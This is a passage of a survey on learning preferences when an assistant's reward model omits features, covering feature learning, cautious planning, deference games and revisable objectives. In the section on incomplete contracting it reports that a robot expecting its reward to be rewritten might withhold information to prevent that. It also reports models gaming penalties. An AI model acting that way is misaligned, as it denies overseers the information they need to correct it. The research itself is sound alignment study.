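A missing option is often easier to add than a missing feature. If the night train differs from the day train only in price, hours and legroom, the assistant can score the night train with the weights it already has. It must still treat the traveler's old bookings as choices among the options she knew about. A new feature has no weight yet, and the old bookings may be a poor guide for estimating one.

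### Detecting and learning a missing feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) presents an early method for all three steps. A robot arm carries a cup across a table, and its reward is a weighted sum of features such as the cup's angle and height above the table. When the arm passes over a laptop, a person pushes it away. The robot has no feature for distance from the laptop, so it cannot represent the reason for the push.

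The detection test uses β, which measures how reliably a person chooses in the Boltzmann choice model. Most methods fix β in advance, but this robot estimates it from the push. If some weighting of the known features makes the pushed path clearly better than the alternatives, a high β fits the data well. If no weighting does, a β near zero fits best, because the push is then nearly random under the model. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the robot concludes that its features are insufficient.

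The same test could work for bookings. Suppose an assistant knows only about price and hours, and considers only rewards that favour cheap and fast trips. The traveller then books a train that is slower and more expensive than the alternative, and that scores 2 points lower under these rewards. This booking has a probability of 0.12 if β is 1 and 0.5 if β is 0, so the estimate of β falls. But the estimate would also fall if she had clicked on the wrong train. The test also misses a feature whenever the known features already explain her choices. If all the noisy trains are also cheap, a preference for low prices explains her bookings, and β stays high.

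When a person corrects the robot, it goes through these steps:

1. Estimate β from the correction. If it is above the threshold, update the weights as usual and go to step 5.
2. Ask the person for several "feature traces", and train a small neural network on them to compute the missing feature.
3. Add the new feature with a weight of 0, leaving the other weights as they were.
4. Return to the correction that started the process, and use it to update the weight of the feature it changed most, which is now the new one.
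5. Plan a new path.

The person gives a feature trace by moving the arm from a position where the feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to one where it is weak. The feature should decrease along the way, so the network can learn from a comparison of any two positions on the trace. Traces in the main experiments averaged 39 positions, and a trace of that length contains 741 pairs.

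Bobu and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, each with one missing feature. With every amount of data they tried, it came closer to the true reward than a neural network that learned the reward from demonstrations of the whole task. Twelve people then taught features in a simulator, and their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to random ones. Rewards that used these features still beat the network trained on an expert's demonstrations, although an expert supplied the corrections that set the rewards' weights.

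In these tests, only the machine was unaware of the missing features, because the researchers told the participants which features to teach. They acknowledge that they did not test features people know only implicitly, and they doubt that people would know how to teach something as abstract as comfort. A longer version, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), presents a method in which a person teaches every feature from scratch, though the gains are less clear when novices do the teaching. The method assumes that the person has a consistent preference ordering, which may not be true of someone who has only just noticed noise.

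### Asking about features the person neglected

In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot has the relevant feature from the start, but the person's teaching is incomplete. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may steer carefully around the laptop but pay little attention to how close the cup comes to people. The person surely knows that hot coffee can burn someone, so this is unawareness only in Steele and Stefánsson's broad sense.

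The robot first sorts its features into three groups. Following a method from *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), it uses how much each feature varies in the demonstrations to tell which ones the person neglected. It also asks a language model ten times whether a typical person would consider a feature necessary for the task, and treats the feature as irrelevant if most answers are no.

It then edits what it learned from the demonstrations. It starts with a normal distribution over the weights, which gives a best estimate of each weight and the uncertainty in that estimate, and changes this distribution as follows.

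| Type of feature | Example | New starting belief about its weight |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Distance from the laptop | The estimate from the demonstrations |
| Neglected | Distance from people | No information either way |
| Irrelevant | Distance from an apple | Close to zero |

Without this edit, the robot might take the person's carelessness as evidence that the cup can safely pass close to people, and it would use its first few questions to unlearn that.

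Each question shows two paths and asks which is better. The robot picks the pair whose answer should reduce its uncertainty about the weights the most. Nearly all of that uncertainty now concerns the neglected feature, so the two paths usually differ in it. The robot can also explain that it is uncertain about this feature and ask the person to focus on it. To interpret the answer, it uses a version of the Boltzmann model in which each feature has its own level of attention:

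$$P(A) = \frac{\exp\bigl(\sum_l \beta_l\, w_l\, \varphi_l(A)\bigr)}{\exp\bigl(\sum_l \beta_l\, w_l\, \varphi_l(A)\bigr) + \exp\bigl(\sum_l \beta_l\, w_l\, \varphi_l(B)\bigr)}$$

Here φ*ₗ*(*A*) is the value of feature *l* on path *A*, *wₗ* is the feature's weight and β*ₗ* is how much attention the person pays to it. A feature with β*ₗ* = 0 does not affect the choice. After giving an explanation, the robot sets β*ₗ* to zero for every feature except the neglected ones.

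In simulations, the edited starting belief beat the standard method by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, across 20 set-ups. Explanations were less reliable. When the demonstrator had neglected only one feature, their results peaked after a few questions and then declined, because answers about one feature don't show how to trade it off against the others.

Merker and colleagues then tested both ideas on 12 people. Each person answered ten questions on each of two tasks under all four combinations of belief (standard or edited) and explanation (with or without). The edited belief and the explanation each significantly improved the reward the robot had learned after ten questions (p < 0.001 for both). Each helped by about the same amount on its own, and using both worked best. Explanations also reduced the workload people reported, from about 25 to about 17 on a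 100-point scale. Even so, people did not significantly prefer having them, and one participant said they liked balancing the features themselves.

The study doesn't show how well the method would work with someone who had not thought of a goal. A simulated demonstrator produced the flawed demonstrations, the researchers told participants all four goals before each condition, and the robot received the correct list of neglected features. Someone who had not thought of a goal might also give it extra weight just because a robot asks them to focus on it, as Conlon's participants did with an attribute after receiving a message about it.

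### Goals and contexts missing from the model

An assistant that talks to people can represent what they want as sentences instead of weights. The system in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) keeps a list of possible goals, such as "I want cocoa" and "I want noodles". After each remark by the user, a language model role-plays a person with each goal in turn, and the system calculates how likely that person would be to make the remark. It then uses these likelihoods to update the probability of each goal by Bayes' rule.

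The list also contains an "Unspecified Goal", for which the language model role-plays a person without any stated goal. If someone asks for something refreshing, this goal may fit the request better than cocoa or noodles. The system then prompts a language model for more goals and recalculates the likelihoods with the longer list.

The unspecified goal works like a catch-all, and the system assigns a probability to the evidence if the catch-all is true, which Romanovskiy advised against. That probability comes from a language model's output when it is given no particular goal, so it is not really the probability of the remark under an unlisted goal. It may still be a useful signal that the list of goals is too short.

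Ma and colleagues tested the system on simulated shoppers and simulated household tasks. Human raters found it no better than a version that kept no list of goals and acted on the conversation directly, although a language model rated it higher on the shopping tasks. The simulated users had a complete description of what they wanted from the start, so again only the machine's knowledge of those wants was incomplete.

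Sometimes the model already has the feature but doesn't capture when it matters. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a robot that can pass close to a stove when it is off but should keep away when it is hot. The person's concern for safety is the same in both cases. The method learns a "calibrated feature", which adjusts the feature for distance from the stove according to the rest of the scene. The robot shows the person two scenes and asks which one better respects a single feature. For example, an empty mug near a laptop respects the feature "distance from the laptop" better than a full one does.

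In simulations, after the same number of preparatory questions, this approach needed about a tenth as many preference questions as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. Twelve people also taught the robot how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person. Six wanted roughly the same thing, while the other six described five variations. The people supplied contextual effects that the robot lacked, though some may have worked out their answers during the session.

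Noise might matter to the traveller on a morning when she has to work, but hardly at all on the way home. An assistant that doesn't distinguish between these situations could wrongly conclude that her tastes have changed.

### Learning unforeseen factors from an expert

An agent can also detect a gap when its experience seems contradictory. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a barley farmer. If two harvests are identical in every respect the agent can describe but have different rewards, the agent must be missing a factor. It already knows that it cares about yield and protein, so it asks an expert "what else do I care about?", and the expert might answer "bad publicity". The expert mentions at most one new factor at a time, and can also suggest an action the agent had never considered, such as applying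 pesticide.

The agent is unaware of parts of the problem, while the expert knows all of it and never makes mistakes. The traveller cannot be such an expert for her assistant, because she too is unaware of parts of the problem.

When the agent learns of a new factor, such as temperature, it usually cannot find out what the temperature was in earlier harvests. It could judge explanations that involve temperature by recent data only, and all the others by the full record, but comparisons like this tend to favour the explanation judged on less data. The agent instead discards the old records and keeps the probabilities it had drawn from them. Suppose it had a credence of 0.6 that rain alone affects yield, and 0.4 that rain and soil both do. If it gives a tenth of each to a version that adds temperature, its credences are:

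| Causes of yield | Without temperature | With temperature added |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Rain and soil | 0.36 | 0.04 |

The ratio between the two old explanations is still 3 to 2. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) uses a similar rule for problems with many steps, and compares the growing set of hypotheses to Karni and Vierø's reverse Bayesianism. The agent at first keeps its estimates of how good each situation is, which amounts to assuming that the new factor makes no difference until the agent has evidence from experience that it does.

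Keeping the old probabilities helped. Innes and colleagues tested agents on randomly generated problems with rewards between 0 and 50 and measured how much reward each agent lost per decision compared with the best policy. The table gives the results after 3,000 pieces of evidence for the problems on which their main agent did best and worst.

| Agent | Loss on the best problem | Loss on the worst problem |
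|---|---|---|
| Keeps old probabilities | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Resets them after each discovery | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| Knows every factor from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The underlying problem stayed the same throughout each simulation, which made old probabilities more useful than they might otherwise be. The agent also learned from outcomes in the world, whereas a learner that relies on a person's choices faces a further difficulty, because the person may have made those choices without considering the new factor.

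### Cheap seats that happened to be noisy

None of these experiments followed a person who noticed a new feature partway through. How the learner treats that person's earlier choices can make a large difference, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a group of travellers with the same tastes repeatedly choose between two train seats, one of which costs 10 euros more. In half of the early choices, the cheaper seat is in a noisy carriage and the more expensive one is in a quiet carriage. In the other half, both seats are in quiet carriages. At first nobody thinks about noise. Then the travellers notice it and make ten more choices.

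| | Took the cheaper seat when it was noisy and the other quiet | Took the cheaper seat when both were quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Before noticing noise | 73 of 100 | 73 of 100 |
| After noticing noise | 3 of 10 | Not asked |

If the learner adds a feature for noise and refits the reward to the early choices, it will infer that the travellers don't mind noise. The log-odds of taking the cheaper seat are ln(73/27) ≈ 0.99 in both columns. They equal the value of saving 10 euros when both seats are quiet, and that value minus the penalty for noise when the cheaper seat is noisy, so the fitted penalty is zero.

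Adding the ten new choices to the old ones hardly helps. In the combined data, the travellers took the noisy seat in 76 of 110 choices, which gives log-odds of about 0.80. The estimated penalty for noise is then 0.99 − 0.80 = 0.19 points, or about 2 euros. The 100 old choices outweigh the ten new ones, although they contain no information about how much the travellers mind noise.

The learner could instead keep the ratios between its old weights and give noise a new, wide prior centred on zero. If other bookings had shown that saving an hour is worth 20 euros, it would keep that value and use only the new choices to estimate the cost of noise. The log-odds of those choices are ln(3/7) ≈ −0.85, so noise costs about 0.99 + 0.85 = 1.84 points, or 18.50 euros. With only ten choices, any cost from about 4 to 33 euros would fit reasonably well, but the estimate is no longer stuck near zero.

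This resembles reverse Bayesianism, but the analogy is only illustrative, because weights are not credences and Karni and Vierø's theorem does not cover them. Innes and Lascarides make the comparison for beliefs about how the world works, not for what someone wants. The starting belief in Merker and colleagues' method is similar in that it keeps the well-taught weights and leaves the neglected ones open, but they do not connect it with reverse Bayesianism.

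The learner can get much the same result by keeping all the data and setting the attention to noise to zero for the early choices. *Masked IRL* (2025) offers some support for marking irrelevant features explicitly. In simulated robot tasks, reward models that used such a mask did at least as well as a model that received the person's instructions only as an extra input and could overfit to accidental correlations. For the train seats, the learner would also need to know roughly when the travellers began to notice noise.

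### When price had stood in for quiet

Keeping the old ratios fails if the travellers had been responding to noise indirectly. Suppose they had learned from experience that more expensive seats were more restful, without knowing why. Saving 10 euros was worth 2 points to them, but they also expected a seat costing 10 euros more to be 1 point more comfortable. The cheaper seat therefore had a net advantage of 1 point whether or not it was noisy, so in their early choices they took it about 73% of the time in both kinds of choice, exactly as in the first example.

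Once they notice noise, they judge comfort by the carriage and no longer by the price.

| | Before noticing noise | After noticing noise |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent value of saving 10 euros | 1 point | 2 points |
| Value of saving an hour | 2 points | 2 points |
| Cost of a noisy seat | Not considered | 1 point |
| Take the cheaper seat when it is noisy and the other quiet | 73% | 73% |
| Take the cheaper seat when both are quiet | 73% | 88% |

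A learner that keeps the old weight for price would see the person choose a cheap, noisy seat over an expensive, quiet one as often as before. It would conclude that the person doesn't mind noise, when in fact they would pay 5 euros to avoid it. Refitting all the data leads to the same mistake. The learner would also keep the wrong ratio between time and price. An hour had seemed to be worth 20 euros, but it is worth only 10 now that price is no longer a sign of comfort.

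The learner cannot tell from the old data which of the two examples applies. It could find out by offering the travellers pairs of equally quiet seats that differ only in price. If they still take the cheaper seat about 73% of the time, the old weight for price is probably sound. If the figure rises to 88%, the old weight had mixed the effect of quiet with that of price. Ten choices would not be enough to distinguish the two cases, since the travellers would be expected to take the cheaper seat about seven times in the first and nine in the second.

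The learner could also ask the person whether they used to expect more expensive seats to be more comfortable. If they say yes, the learner should re-estimate the weight for price from new choices. It may still be able to keep other old ratios, such as how the person traded hours against legroom, if they hadn't taken either one as a sign of quiet.

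## Acting cautiously on preferences that may leave something out

An assistant often has to book the next trip before it can find out whether its reward model has left something out. Conservative treatment means holding back from the model's recommendations because the model may be incomplete. This differs from the conservatism of reverse Bayesianism, which limits how much a person changes her beliefs after a discovery. An assistant could keep its old weights in the same proportions and still act on them without caution, or it could discard them all and book nothing until it had better ones.

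### What an incomplete objective can cost

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a principal who values *L* attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only some of them. She always prefers more of each attribute, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The robot keeps changing the world to score higher on the proxy, as far as the resources allow.

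Suppose the traveller values speed and quiet, but her assistant's objective mentions only speed. Let *x* be speed and *y* be quiet, with 0 as an ordinary amount of either, and let her utility and her budget be

$$U(x, y) = -2^{-x} - 2^{-y}, \qquad x + y \le 0$$

Every point she loses on an attribute doubles the harm that attribute does her. Once she has spent her budget, each extra point of speed means one less point of quiet. The assistant starts from a slow, quiet trip and keeps making it faster.

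| Speed (the proxy) | Quiet | Her utility |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −2.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | −1 | −2.5 |
| 2 | −2 | −4.25 |
| 4 | −4 | −16.1 |
| 6 | −6 | −64.0 |

The first step helps her, because she had more quiet than she needed and too little speed. After that, every step makes her worse off while the proxy score keeps rising.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level if two conditions hold. First, for every level *u*, the possible states with utility of at least *u* must form a closed and bounded set, so that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad for the principal. Second, some attribute that the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough. For example, if no carriage scored below −2 for quiet, the assistant would stop at the fourth row.

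The condition about directions fails if her utility is *x* + *y*, because every trade leaves her exactly as well off. It holds, roughly, when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less and less compared with the resources it uses.

The theorem describes a robot that optimises without limit, but an assistant choosing between five trains will usually stop long before the last row. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that developers often limit optimisation by keeping a trained model close to its starting point or by stopping training early. This also limits how much value the system can produce. The traveller would do best if her assistant stopped at the second row, but an assistant that compares only speed cannot tell which row is best for her.

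Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that leaves every unmentioned attribute as it was, so that any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. In the example, the assistant would have to hold quiet at 1. Her budget would then allow no more speed, so she would miss the improvement from −2.5 to −2. The robot also needs to know which attributes to leave alone, and they accept that this is difficult when the set is large and unknown.

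Planning for the worst case achieves even less. The robot might give up a huge amount of quiet for a tiny gain in speed, so the only way to rule out a loss is to switch it off immediately, which gains nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get better guarantees by assuming that the robot wastes no resources and letting the principal update the proxy over time.

### Avoiding outcomes of uncertain value

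*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) offers a less drastic kind of caution. It treats a hand-written reward as possibly incomplete evidence of what its designer wants. The method takes the written reward, the environment she had in mind when writing it, and a set of candidate rewards she might have meant. It assigns higher probability to a candidate if the behaviour the written reward would have produced in that environment scores well under that candidate.

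The paper's test uses a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Its designer writes the reward for a map without lava, so candidate reward functions that penalise lava heavily fit the evidence as well as those that don't. When the robot is put on a map with lava, it goes around the lava because its risk-averse planning marks down outcomes whose reward is uncertain.

The same idea can apply to noise. Suppose the assistant has a feature for noise, but the traveller's bookings never showed how much it matters to her. A cheap noisy train is worth 3 points more than a quiet one if she doesn't mind noise, and 5 points less if she does. The assistant assigns a probability of 0.8 to the first case and 0.2 to the second.

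| The assistant's rule | What it books | Average result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward | The noisy train | 1.4 | −5 |
| Best worst case | The quiet train | 0 | 0 |
| Average minus one standard deviation | The quiet train | 0 | 0 |
| Ask her first | Whichever she prefers | 2.4, minus the cost of asking | 0, minus the cost of asking |

The standard deviation for the noisy train is 3.2, so its score under the third rule falls to −1.8. Risk-averse planning protects her from the loss of 5, but she gets 1.4 fewer points on average.

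*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar rule in a small grid, where an agent can reach its goal faster by crossing a tile of unknown reward. Going by average reward, the agent values crossing at 8.0 and going round at 5.2, so it crosses. When it subtracts two standard deviations, the value of crossing falls to 2.7 and it goes round. *TAP* (2026) describes tests with the same structure for language-model agents. A hidden state determines whether the actions a task requires are safe or may cause harm. Because the harmful state is rare, a shortcut earns more on average than a careful path, so training on average reward alone would favour the shortcut even though its worst outcomes are far worse.

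Risk-averse rules may also need a reference point, and the choice of reference point can change which option counts as cautious. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists two ways to apply such rules: maximising the worst-case reward, or comparing each state with some baseline features. The figures for the traveller use the quiet train as the baseline. If she usually takes the noisy train, the assistant might use that instead. Switching to the quiet train would then either lose her 3 points or gain her 5, so a worst-case rule would keep her on the noisy one.

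### Asking before acting

In the example, asking has the highest average result as long as it costs her less than 1 point. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives the general calculation:

$$\text{value of asking} = \mathbb{E}[\text{best value after the answer}] - \text{best value now} - \text{cost of asking}$$

For the noisy train, this is 2.4 − 1.4 = 1 point, minus the penalty for asking her. If noise could at most reduce the train's advantage from 3 points to 1, the assistant would book the same train whatever she answered, and the question would only waste her time.

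*When to Ask a Question* (2026) models an AI tool that can ask about some of a user's preferences before guessing the rest. Each user starts from one of two typical profiles, and each preference differs from that profile with some probability. Depending on that probability, the tool does best by asking nothing or by asking one or more questions. Questions help more when the answers also reveal something about the preferences the tool didn't ask about.

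The assistant also has to know what to ask about. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the designer sets the weights of a few features at a time and the method sets the rest. She can judge the effects of those few features without worrying about every unusual case, but the method still needs a list of features to choose from.

*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) lets people answer "I don't know" to questions about features. When they do, the robot learns only from their choice between the two options. It also avoids questions they are likely to skip, predicting a skip when every feature seems about equally likely to be the answer. This prediction fits someone who finds a question hard, but a person who has never thought of noise might confidently answer "price".

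In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), none of the trained language-model agents learned to ask for clarification when a request left it unclear which contact the user meant. The paper concludes that agents need positive examples of asking. It also describes cautious measures that don't depend on asking, such as marking tools as read-only or destructive and blocking actions that are hard to reverse. Blocking such actions could stop an assistant from buying a non-refundable train ticket without permission, but it wouldn't warn the user that the carriage is noisy.

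### Penalising side effects

Another approach penalises an agent for changing what it could do later. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe two earlier versions. Relative reachability penalises actions that make other states harder to reach. Attainable utility preservation penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals:

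$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,a_0)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,a_0)}$$

Here *R* is the ordinary reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and *a*₀ is a baseline action such as doing nothing. *Qᵢ* measures how well the agent could still achieve auxiliary goal *i* after an action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The designer has to supply the baseline, the auxiliary goals and λ.

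The penalty can protect a goal the designer left out, because an action that affects many auxiliary goals probably affects the omitted one too. Suppose an assistant can buy either of two tickets for the same train and has two auxiliary goals, travelling on another day and taking another route.

| | Reward | Travelling another day | Taking another route | Penalty before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
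| Buy nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Refundable ticket | 5 | 9 | 9 | 0.1 |
| Non-refundable ticket | 7 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |

The assistant buys the non-refundable ticket if λ is below 5, the refundable one if λ is between 5 and 50, and nothing if λ is above 50. With the refundable ticket, she can still change her plans if she discovers a reason to, even one the assistant could not have predicted. But a refundable ticket for a noisy carriage would have the same penalty as one for a quiet carriage, because both leave the auxiliary goals equally achievable.

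Overman and Bayati suggest adjusting λ from experience. After each action, the system increases λ in proportion to the observed loss minus a target rate. If the target is 5% and each outcome is either bad (a loss of 1) or fine (a loss of 0), a bad outcome raises λ 19 times as much as a fine one lowers it. The average loss then converges to the target or below, provided a large enough λ eventually prevents harm. Someone has to recognise each loss, but need not know its cause. The traveller could report a bad trip before realising that noise was the problem. But the assistant would become more cautious only after the bad trip, and this wouldn't help if the baseline was noisy too.

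Recent experiments show that penalties can reduce harm but sometimes make agents less helpful. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents do favours for one another that may harm an absent team. A penalty for such harm reduced the share of risky favours that caused it from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic feedback on what their earlier actions had broken seemed to help the agents keep granting favours in safer ways.

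*RLVP* (2026) got better results by penalizing violations of specific rules, such as failing to check a precondition before acting. On a set of command-line tasks, harmful actions fell to about a sixth, and the success rate did not clearly change. The small model rarely completed the tasks with or without the penalties, but with them it took about three times as many productive actions, so it had not simply become passive.

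*RLNVR* (2025) reports the opposite problem, in which penalties for repetition, copying and several other faults together outweighed the rewards for good writing. The model learned that repeating simple text from its input was the safest strategy. The designers had to cut the penalties by 60–75%.

### Deferring to someone who cannot choose

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, examine when an assistant should leave a decision to the person it serves. They use an assistance game, in which the assistant tries to maximise the person's utility without knowing what it is. The assistant can carry out its proposed action, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then allows or stops the action.

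Using the earlier figures, suppose the traveller gets the quiet train if the assistant does nothing. Booking the noisy train is worth 1.4 points on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If she always knows and chooses what is best for her, deferring is worth 2.4. If she chooses wrongly with probability *e*, deferring is worth 2.4 − 3.4*e*, so the assistant should defer if she errs less than about 29% of the time.

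An assistant that is certain she doesn't mind noise has no such reason to defer. It calculates that booking is worth 3 points and that asking her could only introduce a mistake. Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring is never optimal if the person sometimes errs and the assistant has no uncertainty about her utility. If deferring carries a penalty, an assistant without that uncertainty will not defer even to someone who never errs. In 1,000 simulations, a learner that kept only its best estimate of the person's utility never deferred, unlike learners that kept track of their uncertainty.

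They then argue that forced choices can make a rational person look error-prone. Suppose the cheap train is 4 points better for the traveller's budget and 4 points worse for her rest, and she has no settled way to weigh budget against rest. If she has to choose, she gives more weight to money on some days and to rest on others. In their model, the standard deviation of the apparent noise in her choices is proportional to the gap between the two differences, here 4 − (−4) = 8. If one train were a point better for both budget and rest, the gap would be zero and she would choose it every time.

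A standard reward model would infer from her inconsistent choices that the trains are about equally good. If they were, a one-euro discount on either should decide her choice, but if she cannot compare them, the discount will hardly affect it. An assistant that recorded "I can't choose" could distinguish the two cases. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) provides some evidence that optional answers help. In tests with 100 simulated users, a learner did better when the users could answer "about equal" than when they had to pick. However, finding two options about equal is different from being unable to compare them.

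Benavoli and colleagues propose learning several utilities for each person, such as one for money and one for rest. If the person is rational, then deferring to them is never dominated, meaning that neither acting nor doing nothing is clearly better. This doesn't show that deferring is best, or that deference requires incomplete preferences, because an assistant with a single utility and enough uncertainty about it may also defer. Their stronger point is that forcing people to choose discards information the assistant needs.

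In the model, the person keeps the status quo unless the proposal is better. The model also assumes a complete list of possible states. Benavoli and colleagues leave open how an assistant should revise its beliefs when that list changes, as it does when the traveller becomes aware of noise.

### Deferring to someone who cannot see

In that game, the person knows enough to judge the proposal. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, consider a person and an assistant who each see only part of the situation. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files. The assistant knows which operating system version the code is for, and the user knows which version is on the computer. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

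| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always defers, the user should allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. The two do better if the assistant runs code for version 1.0 without asking and defers only about code for version 2.0. The average is then (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The user reasons perfectly in both cases, but she can't see which code she is approving.

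Giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions, if the user knows only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should let her decide every time, for an average of 1. If she knows the full number, the best plan has the assistant run one type of code without asking, and the average rises to 4/3. These results assume that deferring has no penalty and happens only once.

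An assistant can always defer without loss if the user already knows everything it knows, or if it can tell her everything it has observed. It might tell the traveller, for example, that the cheap train is noisy. But Garber and colleagues assume that the user knows what every combination would be worth to her, so she is uncertain but not unaware. Someone who has never considered noise may read "noisy carriage" in the booking details and approve it just as readily. The assistant would have to help her think about what the noise would be like, and like any such prompt, this might influence her answer.

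The assistant can also misread a correction. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) describes a robot helping someone build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, the only right move for shape A is to place a block at the side, while shape B allows a block at the side or on top. Suppose she wants A, but the robot's initial credence in A is 0.3. If she places a block at the side, that credence rises to 0.6 / 1.3 ≈ 0.46, and the robot finishes shape B. Placing a block on top would also lead to B. Whenever the robot's initial credence in B is above two thirds, she has no move that will get her shape A.

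This happens because the robot interprets her moves as if she were working alone. A robot can work out what she wants if it expects her to choose moves partly to inform it. But both shapes are already on its list. If she had just thought of a third, interpreting her moves better would not be enough.

### Unnoticed features and the cost of waiting

A system can sometimes be cautious even about things it has no named feature for. In two versions of the lava test in *Inverse Reward Design*, the designer had not built a feature for lava. The robot still avoided lava by reasoning from its raw observations, in which lava looked different from the terrain on the training map. Similarly, an assistant could hesitate before booking a kind of train that the traveller had never taken.

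This works better for expansions than for refinements. A new kind of train looks unfamiliar, but the traveller had taken the noisy trains all year, so nothing about them would have seemed new to the assistant. Reserving credence for a catch-all, "something she hasn't thought of", wouldn't help the assistant choose between trains either if it could apply to any of them.

Waiting can do harm too. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, switching off the robot leaves the world as it was. But if the assistant delays a booking until the traveller answers a question, the fare may rise or the train may sell out. If it never mentions the night train because she might not like it, she may later wish it had. An assistant should therefore estimate the value of doing nothing as it would for any other option, including what she might come to regret about it.

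## Keeping inferred preferences open to revision

Caution limits the damage an assistant can do when it only partly knows what the traveller wants, but it doesn't help the assistant learn the rest. Under the revisable treatment, the assistant stores each inferred preference with the options and features she was aware of at the time. When she discovers something new, the assistant reopens only the preferences that the discovery might change.

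| Stored preference | What she had in view | When she hears of the night train | When she notices noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day train is the best way to go | Day train, plane | Reopen | Reopen |
| Saving an hour is worth 20 euros | Price, hours, legroom | Keep for daytime trips | Reopen if dearer or faster trips were also quieter |
| Vegetarian meals | The full menu | Keep | Keep |

Without the second column, the assistant would know only that she thought the day train was best, not whether she had ever turned down the night train. It is harder to decide which inferred preferences a discovery affects. For example, she may mind travelling while asleep less than travelling while awake, so hearing of the night train could affect how much she would pay to save time. The assistant will sometimes have to ask her whether a discovery has changed a preference.

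### Planning to renegotiate

People who write contracts have the same problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to a contract between a principal and a worker. A complete contract would specify what the worker receives for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts do not, even when they look complete. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 does not specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

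Some gaps in a contract exist because nobody thought of the contingency, or because covering it would cost too much. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose. If they expect to know more later, they may do better to sign an incomplete contract now and either renegotiate it or let a court fill the gap. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see a close parallel in designers who plan to revise a reward after watching a system use it. These designers must weigh the risk of releasing the system early against the value of waiting for better information.

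The analogy is weaker for motives. A human contractor has their own interests and needs a reason to put the principal's first, while an AI system in principle has only the goal its designers give it. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a conflict can arise once the system is pursuing a stated reward that differs from what people want. A robot that predicts its reward will be rewritten might withhold information to prevent the change. For instance, an assistant rewarded for cheap bookings would have a reason not to ask the traveller how she slept, because her answer might lead to its reward being rewritten.

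Human contracts rely on law and custom to supply terms that nobody wrote down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to use them too. This would help with considerations that most people share, such as not leaving a passenger at a closed station overnight, but less with how much a particular traveller minds noise.

### Updating the objective at intervals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who showed that pursuing a fixed incomplete objective can do unlimited harm, also studied a principal who reviews the objective at regular intervals. At each review, she looks at the state of the world and switches the robot off, keeps the objective or replaces it. The objective can still include only some of the attributes she values. They showed that she should choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is how much one more unit would add to her utility relative to the resources that unit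 requires.

In the earlier example, the traveller's utility is −2^(−*x*) − 2^(−*y*), where *x* is speed and *y* is quiet, and gaining a point of one means losing a point of the other. She starts at a speed of −1 and a quiet of 1, with a utility of −2.5. Her utility is more sensitive to speed (about 1.39) than to quiet (about 0.35), so she tells the assistant to pursue speed. If she reviews the objective after one point of change, both attributes are at 0, both sensitivities are 0.69 and her utility is −2. This is the best she can do, so she stops the assistant.

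If she waits for three points of change, she finds that speed is 2, quiet is −2 and utility is −4.25. She then tells the assistant to pursue quiet, and three points later she is back where she started. The guarantee therefore requires the robot to change the world slowly compared with how often she reviews it. It also requires the robot not to waste resources.

The result assumes that she can judge every attribute at each review, including those the current objective omits. A traveller who has never thought about noise would see no reason to replace speed, no matter how often the assistant consulted her. Regular reviews let her report a discovery only after she has made it.

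### Preferences that change from round to round

In Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, the principal's preference can change every round. She knows her current preference and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. They measure their regret over *T* rounds against the best fixed pair of policies, one for each of them, chosen with hindsight:

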